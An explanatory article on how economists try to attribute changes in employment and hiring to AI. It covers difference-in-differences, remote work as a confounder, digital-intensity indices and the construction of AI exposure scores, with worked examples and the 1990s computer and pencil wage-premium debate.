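# Digital intensity, AI exposure and the problem of attributing changes at work to AI

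## What studies of AI and work compare

Economists and labour researchers study how artificial intelligence (AI) changes employment, hiring, pay, the tasks that make up a job and the quality of the work. Workplace disruption means any such change, whether it follows from a new technology or some other shock. Research grew quickly after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write text and code). Language models are the best-known form of generative AI, which is AI that produces text, code or images.

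The findings conflict. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists research that found falling employment or hiring of young people in AI-exposed occupations in the United States and Sweden. It also lists research in which this pattern became considerably weaker once researchers accounted for remote work, and research that found no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived. Researchers also disagree about how to tell which jobs are exposed to AI, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, warns in a review that results can change with the measure a researcher picks.

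### Why researchers have to infer the effect

Researchers can measure AI's effect on a single task by giving the tool to a random half of a group and comparing how long everyone takes. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed such experiments in *AI and jobs* and found productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. These gains don't show how employment will change, because faster work may lead a firm to cut jobs, or may let it lower its prices, sell more and hire. Observing AI's effect on employment as directly would require an otherwise identical economy without language models.

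Employers' own accounts don't settle whether AI caused changes at work. AI featured in 40% of layoff narratives in May 2026, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the economics newsletter Forked Lightning. But the Brookings reviewer points out that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming a hiring freeze on AI than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

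Because researchers can't observe the same economy without AI, they rank occupations, firms or regions by how strongly AI ought to affect them, pick a date (usually ChatGPT's release), and compare how the top and bottom of the ranking changed. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, compared both occupations within states and firms, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses the date of a contract review instead of ChatGPT's release, and ranks technical roles by how much coding they involve. Four quarters after the review, junior hiring in the more code-heavy roles had fallen by 0.18 log points, or about 16%, relative to the less code-heavy ones.

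### Difference-in-differences

Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that in 2022 employers in the occupations most open to AI gave 40 of every 100 new jobs to juniors, and in 2025 they gave them 30. That percentage is the junior share. In occupations that AI hardly touches, the junior share went from 35 to 31 over the same years. The AI-affected group lost 10 points, but the other group lost 4 with no AI to speak of, so the researcher treats 4 points as the loss that would have happened anyway:

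(30 − 40) − (31 − 35) = −10 + 4 = −6

The estimated effect of AI is a fall of 6 points. The method is attractive because the starting levels cancel out, so it doesn't matter that the two groups always hired juniors at different rates. But it assumes that the two groups' hiring rates would have moved in parallel without AI. Nobody can check that for the years after 2022, because there is no record of those years without AI, so researchers look at the years before. If the groups were already drifting apart, which is called a pre-trend, the 6-point estimate is less trustworthy.

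*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which has shaped much of the debate, compares employment in more and less AI-exposed occupations using records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. This gap of 21 percentage points left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The three economists describe these facts without attributing them to AI, partly because the more and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.

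Researchers can make the same comparison with groups defined by something other than AI exposure. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) sorted occupations by whether people can do them remotely. Fortune (2026) reported that software development was in the remote group and nursing in the other. They estimated that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates. But software developers also rank near the top in AI exposure, so someone who compared them with nurses to study AI would find much the same gap and attribute it to AI.

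### Tasks, occupations and O\*NET

To rank occupations by their exposure to AI, researchers treat each one as a bundle of tasks. Most take the tasks from O\*NET, a public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that covers 923 occupations and contains more than 19,000 task statements. The tasks include "present and summarize cases to judges and juries" for lawyers and explaining the blood-drawing procedure to patients for phlebotomists. A researcher or a language model judges whether AI could help with each task, then adds up the judgments to give the occupation a score.

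Judging whether a task is exposed to AI is difficult. A widely used benchmark counts the phlebotomist's explanation as directly exposed, presumably because a chatbot can explain a blood test. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) graded the same task as not exposed at all, along with 534 others that the benchmark had counted as directly exposed. It also recorded no use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the phlebotomist's task. Task descriptions also go out of date. According to O\*NET's *What's New?*, release 31.0 brought new task ratings for 205 occupations, fewer than a quarter of those with data.

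### Intensity, exposure, adoption and use

Researchers can measure four things to assess how much technology reaches a job. People often use the terms for them loosely, so each term is worth defining precisely.

- Digital intensity is how much a sector, firm or job uses digital technology of any kind, such as computers, software, online sales or robots.
- AI exposure is the degree to which AI could do or speed up the tasks of a job, whether or not anyone uses it.
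- AI adoption is whether a firm or worker has started to use AI.
- AI use is how often people use AI, and for which tasks.

Digital intensity measures how digital a workplace is, whether or not any of its technology is AI. A warehouse full of scanners and robots can be highly digital without using chatbots. Jobs that are highly exposed to one technology can even be among the least exposed to another. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) ranks 22 families of jobs by exposure to robots and by exposure to AI, and the two orders are nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect reversal). Construction and extraction work is the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to AI, while the opposite is true of computer and mathematical work. Occupations that AI hardly touches may therefore be undergoing major changes from other technologies, which makes them a problematic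 baseline for measuring AI's effects.

AI exposure scores describe what AI could do. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls them "conjecture" rather than measurement. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues make the narrower criticism that the scores show whether AI could take over a task but leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social conditions that determine whether, and how fast, it does. For example, a model may draft a court filing well, but the rules still require a lawyer to sign it.

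Estimates of AI adoption depend on whether they count firms or workers. Forked Lightning reports that only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of American workers who use it approached 50%. Both can be true, because employees can use chatbots that their employer never bought, and a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. The firm figure puts a rough limit on early effects. If AI had cut the junior share by 10 points in the 5.4% of firms that had adopted it and had no effect elsewhere, the average across all firms would have fallen by about half a point. Forked Lightning concludes that ChatGPT's release is a poor starting date and proposes May 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code.

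Comparing adopters with non-adopters seems to address the weakness of exposure scores, but it introduces a problem those scores mostly avoid, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that already plans to run with fewer staff may buy AI for that reason, and a fast-growing company may buy it because it has money to spend. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see promise in such comparisons but list this self-selection among the difficulties, along with poor measurement and firms that change their hiring in anticipation.

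AI use is the closest of the four to what happens during a working day. Anthropic publishes figures on which occupational tasks people bring to Claude, and whether they hand the task over or work through it with the model. These figures leave out people who use only other companies' chatbots. The Brookings reviewer notes that several clerical and administrative occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use.

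### Four jobs

Four occupations show how these measures, and remote work, line up or come apart.

Software developers score high on nearly every measure because they work on computers, can do so from home, and can use a language model to write much of their code. Lambert and Schindler found developers at the top of both their AI ranking and their remote-work ranking. Developers are therefore an especially poor occupation for separating the effects of AI from those of remote work, yet they appear in almost every account of AI and jobs.

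Bookkeeping clerks are also highly exposed to AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compared what some 900 occupations require with what current AI can do. It found that the gap had effectively closed for office and administrative support workers, who include bookkeeping clerks, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). Whether the job counts as remote depends on the measure. Chmura's *Which Jobs Can Be Done Remotely?* classifies it as remote based on working conditions such as physical closeness to others or time spent outdoors, which shows only that a clerk could work from home. Lambert and Schindler's main measure is the share of job advertisements that offer at least one remote or hybrid day, and an employer can require office attendance even for a job that could be done from home. A bookkeeping clerk who must come in every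 day would be useful evidence, since AI could affect the job while remote work did not.

Family therapists are close to the reverse case. They can see clients by video, but much of their work depends on trust between people, and Quartz (2026), summarising research from the University of Pennsylvania, names therapists among the jobs with the lowest AI exposure. If hiring of young therapists fell as steeply as hiring of young developers, AI would be an unlikely explanation. Lambert and Schindler leave out community and social-service occupations, which include family therapists. They say they excluded groups because hiring in them is often centralised or varies too little, or because one of the exposure measures lacks the data.

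A warehouse picker collects the items in each order from the shelves. The job has low exposure to language models because they can't lift boxes, and nobody can do it from home. The picker may nonetheless spend the whole shift following instructions from software. Lauersen, Larsen and Jakobsen, at Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment, describe warehouse workers who lift on real-time instructions that an algorithm sends to their headsets. *Digitalisation, Automation + Algorithmic Management*, from the transport workers' federation ITF, describes systems that track each worker's output and assign tasks accordingly. A measure of digital intensity would include the picker's equipment, but the picker would score near the bottom on language-model exposure and, in most studies, be placed in the comparison group.

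### Two ways a measure can mislead

A poor measure can lead a researcher to credit AI with the effect of something else. In the invented example, junior hiring fell 10 points in the AI-affected occupations and 4 points elsewhere. Suppose that remote work spread mainly in the AI-affected occupations, made employers there more reluctant to hire beginners, and accounts for 5 of the 10 points. AI's own effect is then 1 point, but the calculation still gives 6. Remote work is a confounder here because it moves with the measure and also affects the outcome, and leaving it out causes omitted-variable bias. In *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* (WFH is working from home), Serôdio lists other possible confounders, most of them within six years, including the pandemic, the commodity-price shock after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the inflation that followed and the end of near-zero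 interest rates. Such a shock distorts the comparison only if it fell harder on one group than on the other, and Serôdio doubts that a weak economy or higher interest rates would single out AI-exposed jobs. He finds remote work a far more plausible confounder.

The opposite mistake is to miss an effect that AI does have. Suppose AI also reached the comparison group and caused 2 of the 4 points lost there. Background changes then account for only 2 points, and AI lowered the junior share in the more affected occupations by 8 points, but the calculation still gives 6. It subtracts the whole change in the comparison group as background, including the part AI caused. This is most likely to happen with the warehouse picker. If an algorithm speeds up the picker's work and a study classifies the picker as "low AI exposure", the strain becomes part of the baseline, and office jobs look better off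 by comparison than they are. Some scheduling programs follow fixed rules that few people would call AI, so a researcher has to decide what counts as AI before deciding which group the picker belongs in.

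## Digital intensity and why it stands in for AI

Statisticians scored sectors and firms on their use of digital technology for years before they asked about AI, and many researchers use those scores to study AI. This works less well when a score reflects other technology, since a robot or a webshop may raise it just as an AI system may.

### What raises a digital intensity score

In 2018 Calvino and colleagues at the OECD published *A taxonomy of digital intensive sectors*, which classifies 36 sectors using indicators covering 2001 to 2015. The table lists the indicators. ICT stands for information and communication technology.

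| Indicator | What raises it | Would AI raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| ICT investment | Spending a larger share of investment on ICT equipment and software | Yes, as one kind of software among many |
| ICT purchases | Buying in more ICT goods and services as inputs | Yes, for example through a subscription to an AI service |
| Robots | Having more robots for every hundred employees | Only if robots count as AI |
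| ICT specialists | Employing a larger share of them | Indirectly, if the firm hires people to run its AI |
| Online sales | Earning a larger share of turnover online | Not directly |

These are the seven metrics that the OECD mentions in its guidance on the taxonomy, if equipment and software are counted separately, as are goods and services. The OECD recommends the overall score as a proxy for the digital transformation of sectors, but warns against using it to measure the size of the digital economy. Using the score as a proxy for AI goes beyond that recommendation. The newest figures date from 2013–15, about seven years before ChatGPT, so a researcher who applies them to hiring after 2022 has to assume that sectors kept their places in the taxonomy. The OECD notes that a sector's place in the early 2000s could differ from its place a decade later.

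A single score also does not show which technologies a sector uses. Car makers might score high because of their robots, and retailers because of their online sales. Including robots is a particular problem for a study of AI, because the jobs most exposed to robots are generally the least exposed to AI.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, scores individual firms. Its Digital Intensity Index, first compiled in 2015, gives a firm one point for each of twelve items. Eurostat (2024) classes 0–3 points as very low, 4–6 as low, 7–9 as high and 10–12 as very high, and treats four points as the "basic" level that the EU wants more than 90% of small and medium-sized firms to reach by 2030. The Dutch statistics office lists the items for 2025 in CBS's *Level of digitalisation in companies*:

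- internet access, worth two points (one if more than half of the staff have it for work, one for a download speed of at least 30 megabits per second)
- online sales, worth two points
- paid cloud computing, worth one point, with another for more advanced services
- one point each for a website, social media, data analysis, AI, software that shares information between departments, and software for managing customer relations.

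AI use is therefore part of the index, but it is worth only one point in twelve. It was also in the 2024 version, according to Regione Emilia-Romagna's *Dimensioni questionario Digital Intensity Index 2024*, an Italian copy of the questionnaire. An estate agency reaches the basic level without any AI if its staff are online over a fast connection and it has a website and a social media page.

Most EU businesses that reach the basic level of digital intensity don't use AI. In 2025, 72% of EU businesses reached that level and 20% used AI, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). Even if all the AI users were among the 72%, at most 28% of the firms at the basic level used AI (20 / 72). Looking only at firms with high scores would still include many that don't use AI. Among small and medium-sized firms, 36% scored high or very high but only 19% used AI, so at least 17% of small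 and medium-sized firms scored that high without using it.

Eurostat changes the items in the index from one survey year to the next and warns that this may limit comparisons over time. A sector's score can therefore rise even if its firms have changed nothing. The index also leaves out finance, public administration, education and health care, along with firms of fewer than ten people. This excludes a lot of the office work that researchers studying language models would want to include.

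Some researchers score companies by counting how often their annual reports use terms such as "big data", "cloud computing", "blockchain" and "artificial intelligence", a method common in work on Chinese listed companies. They usually take the logarithm of the count plus one, so that a few very long reports don't dominate. Suppose one manufacturer mentions cloud computing 15 times and AI 4 times, and another mentions AI 15 times and cloud computing 4 times. Both have a count of 19 and a score of about 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20). A researcher could count the AI terms separately, but that count would still measure how much managers write about AI, and they may write about plans or about what investors like to read.

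### Why researchers use these scores for AI

One advantage of using digital intensity as a proxy for AI is that the data cover the years before AI arrived, which a difference-in-differences analysis needs. The OECD's indicators go back to 2001. The scores also come largely from official statistics, so researchers can compare many countries without running a new survey. Data on AI itself are thin for the same years and go out of date quickly. The share of EU businesses using AI rose from 13% to 20% between 2024 and 2025.

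Digital intensity is also an attractive stand-in for AI because it is reasonable to believe that AI spreads where digital tools already are. A program that forecasts demand, for example, needs past sales data in a form it can read, which a firm with good business software already has, and somebody has to connect the two. Calvino (2026), in *AI, human capital and productivity*, a presentation of OECD research, describes the digital transformation as cumulative, with firms building on the expertise and infrastructure they already have. In survey data from 15 countries, advanced technologies such as AI tended to build on fast broadband, cloud services and business software. Firms with more ICT skills were also more likely to use AI.

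An old digital score has an advantage over a current measure of AI adoption because a firm's score from 2015 can't result from its decision to use a chatbot in 2025, or from the hiring plans that led to that decision. If the score still predicts which firms take up AI, a researcher can compare firms that were already likely to adopt it with firms that weren't. This avoids some of the self-selection that makes comparisons of adopters and non-adopters unreliable.

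A sector's digital intensity score doesn't capture differences in AI use between firms in that sector. Calvino reports regressions that estimate a firm's AI use from its sector, size and age. These characteristics account for between 4% (in Italy) and 24% (in Israel) of the variation. Such figures tend to be low when the outcome is a simple yes or no, but they leave plenty of room for firms in the same sector to differ. Size matters a great deal within sectors. Compared with the smallest firms surveyed, those with 250 or more people were 5 percentage points more likely to use AI in South Korea and 37 points more likely in Belgium.

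A deeper problem is that the better a digital score predicts AI use, the harder it becomes to isolate AI's effects. If every firm that adopts AI already had cloud services, business software and ICT specialists, a digital score would identify AI users very well, but any difference in hiring between high and low scorers could come from the AI, the cloud services, the software or the kind of firm that buys all of them. In Calvino's data, AI-using firms were more productive on average, but after the researchers accounted for firms' ICT skills and other digital technology, a statistically significant advantage remained in only two countries. Calvino thinks firms that were already more digital and competitive had probably chosen to use AI. The data predate the generative AI boom, so they provide little evidence about what current tools add.

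A digital intensity score may help predict where AI will be adopted and still be a poor measure of its effects there. Researchers who study how digital tools affect workers' health face the same difficulty.

### A separate score for AI

The OECD has since built a classification for AI alone. *A sectoral taxonomy of AI intensity* (2024) scores sectors on four dimensions, and the OECD's *How do different sectors engage with AI* (2025) explains them. AI human capital measures the demand for workers with AI skills. AI innovation is the share of patents that relate to AI. AI exposure is how far AI could affect a sector's tasks, after allowing for barriers such as cost and regulation. AI adoption is the share of firms that use AI.

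Little of this overlaps with the 2018 taxonomy. Both count specialist staff, but the older one counts everyone who works in ICT, including those who maintain email systems. Robots and online sales raise a sector's digital score but don't directly affect its AI score. A sector that sells mostly through its website, with simple software and no AI specialists, could easily rank high on the 2018 measure and low on the 2024 one.

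The two classifications agree best about the technology industry. IT services score high on all four AI dimensions, and a sector made up largely of ICT specialists is almost certain to score high on digital intensity. The OECD also names media and telecommunications among the sectors with high AI intensity. Pharmaceuticals are harder to place because they score high on AI human capital but low on AI innovation. Drug companies evidently want people who can use AI, but AI makes up only a small part of what they patent. The hiring figure is probably more relevant than the patent figure to what happens to a junior chemist's job, and averaging the four dimensions would obscure the difference between the two.

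Calvino found a similar split among British firms in 2019. Firms that invent AI, or whose main business is AI, were concentrated in the ICT sector, whereas firms that hire people with AI skills were spread more widely across industries. A digital score that is high mainly in the ICT sector would therefore identify firms that make AI better than it identifies firms that use AI, which are the subject of most studies of AI's effect on work.

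### What a single total hides

If a digital score mixes several technologies, researchers can instead estimate each technology's effect separately. *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies* (Prytkova, Petit and colleagues, 2024) does this for 40 technologies in Europe.

The researchers started with 190,714 inventions from patents filed between 2012 and 2021. A language model turned each patent's title into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for titles with similar meanings, and a clustering program sorted the patents into 40 technologies, such as machine learning, 3D printing and mobile payments. The researchers then compared the patents with official descriptions of 271 industries and 433 occupations. For example, a patent for choosing which television advertisement to show a viewer matched the description of the advertising industry, particularly the sentence about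 creating advertising campaigns. After the researchers discarded weak matches, each patent matched about four industries on average. They added up the matches for each technology, giving more weight to patents that other patents often cite.

The result is a measure of exposure, not adoption. To estimate effects on employment, the researchers gave each of 320 European regions an exposure score based on its mix of industries in 2010:

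X_r = Σ_j l_rj × X_j

Here l_rj is the share of region r's workers employed in sector j, and X_j is that sector's average exposure to the 40 technologies. Economists call this a shift-share design. A region with many workers in highly exposed sectors gets a high score, even if its firms did not help invent the technologies.

A one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure raised the share of people aged 15 and over who had a job by 0.91 percentage points between 2012 and 2019, from a starting level of about 50%. Employment of highly educated workers rose by 0.70 points, while that of workers with a mid-level education fell by 0.30 points. The estimated gain for the least educated was 0.53 points, but it was much less certain.

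The results differed when the researchers estimated the effect of each technology separately, holding exposure to the others constant. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, reduced employment, as did industrial robots, electronic messaging, mobile payments and social networking. Technologies including 3D printing, remote monitoring and e-learning increased it. Anyone who used total digital exposure as a stand-in for AI would therefore have reported that AI created jobs in these regions, even though the estimated effect of machine learning was negative. Prytkova and colleagues also stress that a study of AI or robots alone can miss the wider gains from digital technology.

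The total also makes very different jobs look alike. Clerical workers and machine operators had the highest overall exposure of any broad occupational groups. But the operators' exposure came almost entirely from physical technologies, such as 3D printing and embedded systems, while the clerks' exposure came from a much broader range that included digital services and payment systems. A researcher who ranked occupations by the total might expect language models to affect both groups equally.

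These estimates also have weaknesses. The 320 regions differ in exposure only because their industries differ, and the researchers calculate that their design contains the equivalent of about six independent observations of technological change. They also ran a placebo test of whether later exposure "predicted" employment changes between 2002 and 2009. It mostly didn't, but regions that were more exposed later may already have been gaining highly educated workers, the group with the largest estimated gain. The estimates for ten separate industries add up to a loss of about half a point, although the overall estimate is a gain. Each industry's estimate uses a different control, so they needn't add up to the overall figure, but the breakdown only weakly supports the idea that growth in services outweighed losses elsewhere. The data end in 2019, so the negative effect of machine learning describes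 an earlier generation of AI, and the effect of chatbots could be different.

### Computers, pencils and pay

Economists had a similar argument about computers in the 1990s. Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, estimated that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15% more than otherwise similar workers who didn't. If that was right, computers could also explain a good part of the growing pay gap between graduates and everyone else.

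The calculation, which Krueger (1991) set out in the working-paper version, used a large US government survey from October 1984 and October 1989. Over those five years the share of workers who used a computer on the job rose from 24.6% to 37.4%. The basic equation was:

ln W = Xβ + αC + ε

W is a worker's hourly wage, X is a set of characteristics such as education and experience, C is 1 if the worker uses a computer at work and 0 otherwise, and ε is everything the equation leaves out. The number of interest is α, the computer premium. With no characteristics in the equation, α was 0.325 in 1989, which means that computer users earned 38.4% more. Krueger then added more and more characteristics, so as to compare workers who were more and more alike:

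| Workers compared | Premium in 1984 | Premium in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Similar education, experience, sex, union membership and so on | 18.5% | 20.6% |
| Also in the same one of 8 broad occupational groups | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| Also in the same one of 44 narrower groups, instead of the 8 | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| Also in the same one of 48 industries | 9.0% | 11.4% |

Each finer comparison lowered the premium, and the estimate in the last row is less than a third of the 1989 figure. It might have fallen further if the survey had recorded everything relevant about each worker. But controls can also remove too much. Krueger pointed out that computer skills may help people get into better-paid occupations. If so, comparing workers only within occupations hides part of the effect of computers on pay.

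Krueger tested in several ways whether computer users earned more simply because they were more able. If ability explained the premium, people who used a computer only at home should have earned nearly as much extra as those who used one only at work. They earned about 7% more than non-users, while those who used one only at work earned about 18% more. Among secretaries, who do fairly similar jobs, computer users earned 9% more in 1989. Krueger also telephoned temporary employment agencies, and 98% of the 83 that answered said employers would pay more for a secretary with computer skills. The typical hourly rates they quoted were $12.77 with computer skills and $9.14 without.

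Other checks were less reassuring. In a survey of young people who had left education after high school, the premium stayed at about 11% when Krueger added test scores and school grades to the equation. But higher test scores went with slightly lower pay in the same data, which suggests that the scores were a poor measure of ability. Another method, which compared people born in different years, produced an implausibly large premium that changed a lot when the equation changed slightly. Among the uses of a computer, email had the largest premium. Krueger thought this was probably because senior executives used it so much, and their high pay presumably didn't come from knowing how to use email.

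Between 1984 and 1989, the extra pay associated with each additional year of education rose from 7.6% to 8.6%. When Krueger took computer use into account, the rise fell from 1.02 percentage points to 0.64, and letting the computer premium grow with education reduced it further. Krueger concluded that the spread of computers could account for between a third and a half of the increase. That conclusion depends on computers actually causing the premium.

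DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The returns to computer use revisited*, tested this with three large German surveys that asked workers about many tools besides computers. They first confirmed that German computer users earned a wage premium very similar to the American one. They then ran the same kind of equation for other tools and found large premiums for using calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils, and also for working while sitting down.

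Almost every worker in Germany could use a pencil, so employers had no reason to pay extra for the skill. The more likely explanation is that people who write at work tend to have better-paid jobs, for reasons that education, experience and the other recorded characteristics don't fully capture. Computers had spread to much the same jobs. The equation shows a premium for anything that is more common in those jobs, whether or not it makes workers more productive.

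DiNardo and Pischke showed that Krueger's equation couldn't establish how much of the premium was real. Computers may still have affected pay, since using one took training in a way that using a pencil didn't, and some of Krueger's evidence, such as the agencies' pay rates, doesn't come from the equation. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a working paper from the Levy Economics Institute, compares the premium with the pay that goes with extra schooling. By that measure, learning to use a computer at work was worth about two years of school. The paper calls this unlikely, which seems right, given that the premium persisted while the share of workers using computers nearly doubled, from 25% in 1984 to 47% in 1993. *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) says that research on computers and wages effectively stopped after the pencil result.

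Krueger's main estimates compared pay levels at one point in time, so any permanent difference between desk workers and other workers went into the premium. Most current studies of AI and hiring are less vulnerable to this problem because they use difference-in-differences, which cancels permanent gaps. But remote work reached many desk jobs shortly before ChatGPT, so a researcher who replaced an AI exposure score with a measure of desk work might well find a similar fall in junior hiring.

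## How AI exposure scores are built

Researchers who want to measure AI separately from digital technology in general usually use an exposure score. Most scores are based on O\*NET descriptions of what people do at work, but researchers assess what AI can do in very different ways. Some ask members of the public how AI relates to human abilities, some search patents, and some have people or a language model judge each task.

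### Matching AI applications to abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, started with ten applications of AI, including playing strategy games, recognising images, translating, recognising speech and language modelling. They took the list from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that tracked progress in AI, and matched the applications to the 52 abilities that O\*NET uses to describe occupations, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness.

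To connect the two, they surveyed gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about how closely each application relates to each ability. This gave a number between 0 and 1 for each of the 520 pairs. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten numbers:

A_j = Σ_i x_ij

Here x_ij is how closely application i relates to ability j. If all ten numbers were 0.5, the ability's exposure would be 5. An occupation's score is then a weighted average over its abilities:

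AIOE_k = Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk)

AIOE stands for AI Occupational Exposure. L_jk is how prevalent ability j is in occupation k, and I_jk is how important it is. In O\*NET, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 out of 5 for chief executives, so it counts heavily in their score. Physical strength has a prevalence of 0 for them, so it doesn't count.

The division matters because some jobs need many more abilities than others. Before it, surgeons had the third-highest total in the sample and physicists the fourth. Surgeons need physical and sensory abilities as well as mental ones, and each adds to their total. Dividing by the sum of the weights turns the total into an average, which is much lower for surgeons than for physicists.

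After ChatGPT's release, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, adapted the score to language models. They set the weight of every AI application except language modelling to 0. Telemarketers scored highest, followed by university teachers of English literature. In the original version, the top three were genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries.

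The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, so dropping games, images and music barely changed the overall ranking. One reason is that all the applications relate most strongly to cognitive abilities, as the three researchers had noted in 2021. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on which applications they picked, but the score also can't really separate exposure to chatbots from exposure to image recognition, or from cognitive work in general.

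### Matching patents to tasks

The economist Michael Webb used patents to find out what AI can do. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, he extracted about 8,000 pairs of a verb and its object from 16,400 AI patents, then looked for overlap with job descriptions. If many AI patents describe ways to detect fraud, for example, a job that involves detecting fraud would score higher than one whose tasks rarely appear in AI patents. Webb also scored occupations for exposure to software and to robots, so the three technologies can be compared.

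Patents record what inventors were working on, so scores based on them don't require guessing what AI might do. But companies patent some inventions much more readily than others. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares six exposure scores across broad types of job and finds that Webb's patent-based score is the outlier. It is high for physical and investigative jobs and relatively low for the rest. The average of all six is highest for jobs that involve orderly work with records and data, and lowest for physical jobs. The study suggests that many products built on language models are hard to patent, while robots and scientific tools are easier.

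Researchers sometimes use several scores to check whether their results depend on the choice of score. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022), a study of online job vacancies, used an earlier version of the Felten score, Webb's score and a third index of how suitable tasks are for machine learning. Each depends on different assumptions about what AI can do, so a result that holds for all three is more convincing than one that holds for only one. If the results differ between scores, the researcher still has to decide which assumptions are right.

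### Rating each task

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked a more direct question about each task in O\*NET: would a language model at least halve the time it takes, without making the result worse? They used these labels:

- E0 (not exposed): a language model wouldn't halve the time, or would lower the quality.
- E1 (directly exposed): a chatbot alone could halve the time.
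- E2 (exposed with added software): a chatbot alone couldn't halve the time, but software built on top of a language model could.

"GPTs are GPTs" has a separate label, E3, for tasks that need a system that can handle images, but counts those tasks as E2 in its analysis.

Raters were instructed to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop and a language model. The model could take in 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. Repairing faulty products was E0 because it requires manual work. Booking a restaurant table was E2 because booking websites already exist and a chatbot alone adds little, but someone could build an assistant that makes the booking. Prescribing antihistamines was also E2 because the model could suggest a diagnosis and draft the prescription, but a doctor would still have to decide.

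The researchers, along with contractors who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models, rated about 2,000 general work activities and some individual tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated every task. People and GPT-4 chose the same label 65.6% of the time. They agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but the correlation between their answers was only 0.22. Each labeled only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who picked 15% of tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. Agreement was better for whole occupations, probably because some disagreements about individual tasks cancel out.

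### From labels to a score

To turn the labels into a score for an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues add the share of tasks that are directly exposed to half the share that need added software:

score = E1 + 0.5 × E2

The β score counts directly exposed tasks in full and gives tasks that need software a weight of 0.5. The lower bound, α, counts only the directly exposed tasks, and the upper bound, ζ, counts both kinds in full. The 0.5 weight is an assumption that allows for the extra investment such software requires, and a different weight can change a score a lot.

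Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 5 are directly exposed, 8 need added software and 7 aren't exposed. The directly exposed share is 5/20 = 0.25 and the share that needs software is 8/20 = 0.40. If tasks that need software get a weight of 0.5, the score is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.45. The table shows how the score changes with that weight, both for this occupation and for a second invented one with 8 directly exposed tasks, 1 that needs software and 11 that aren't exposed.

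| Weight on tasks that need software | First occupation | Second occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

As the weight rises from 0 to 1, the first occupation's score more than doubles, passing the second occupation's at a weight of about 0.43.

O\*NET marks tasks as core or supplemental, and in most of the analysis a core task counts twice as much as a supplemental one. If the 5 directly exposed tasks in the first occupation were core and the other 15 supplemental, its score would be 0.56 instead of 0.45. Without any weighting by importance, barbers had a fairly high score, which surprised the researchers, presumably because a barber's paperwork counted for as much as cutting hair.

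A score of 0.45 doesn't mean that AI could save 45% of the worker's time. If all 20 tasks took equally long and a chatbot exactly halved the time for the 5 directly exposed ones, the worker would save 12.5% of their time. If AI also halved the time for the 8 that need additional software, the worker would save 32.5%. Both figures are minimums because a task counts as exposed if AI saves at least half the time.

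The choice of weight also affects estimates for the whole economy. Using human ratings, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 3% of American workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, and 49% did when software and image tools were added. With the half weight, the figure was about 19%.

The line between E1 and E2 has also moved since 2023. The instructions gave reading documents longer than 2,000 words and looking up recent facts online as examples of tasks that needed added software, and ordinary chatbots now do both. If chatbots could also do all 8 software tasks in the first occupation without added software, its score would rise to 0.65 without any change in the job. The labels are still in use. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, from November 2026, has models sort tasks from E0 to E3, once with news items in the prompt and once without.

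### What happens when nine models rate the same tasks

When tasks that need additional software were counted as fully exposed, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as completely exposed, while people rated only 15 that way. Slightly rewording the prompt also changed GPT-4's labels, and the two versions agreed on 76% of tasks. A different model might have given different scores.

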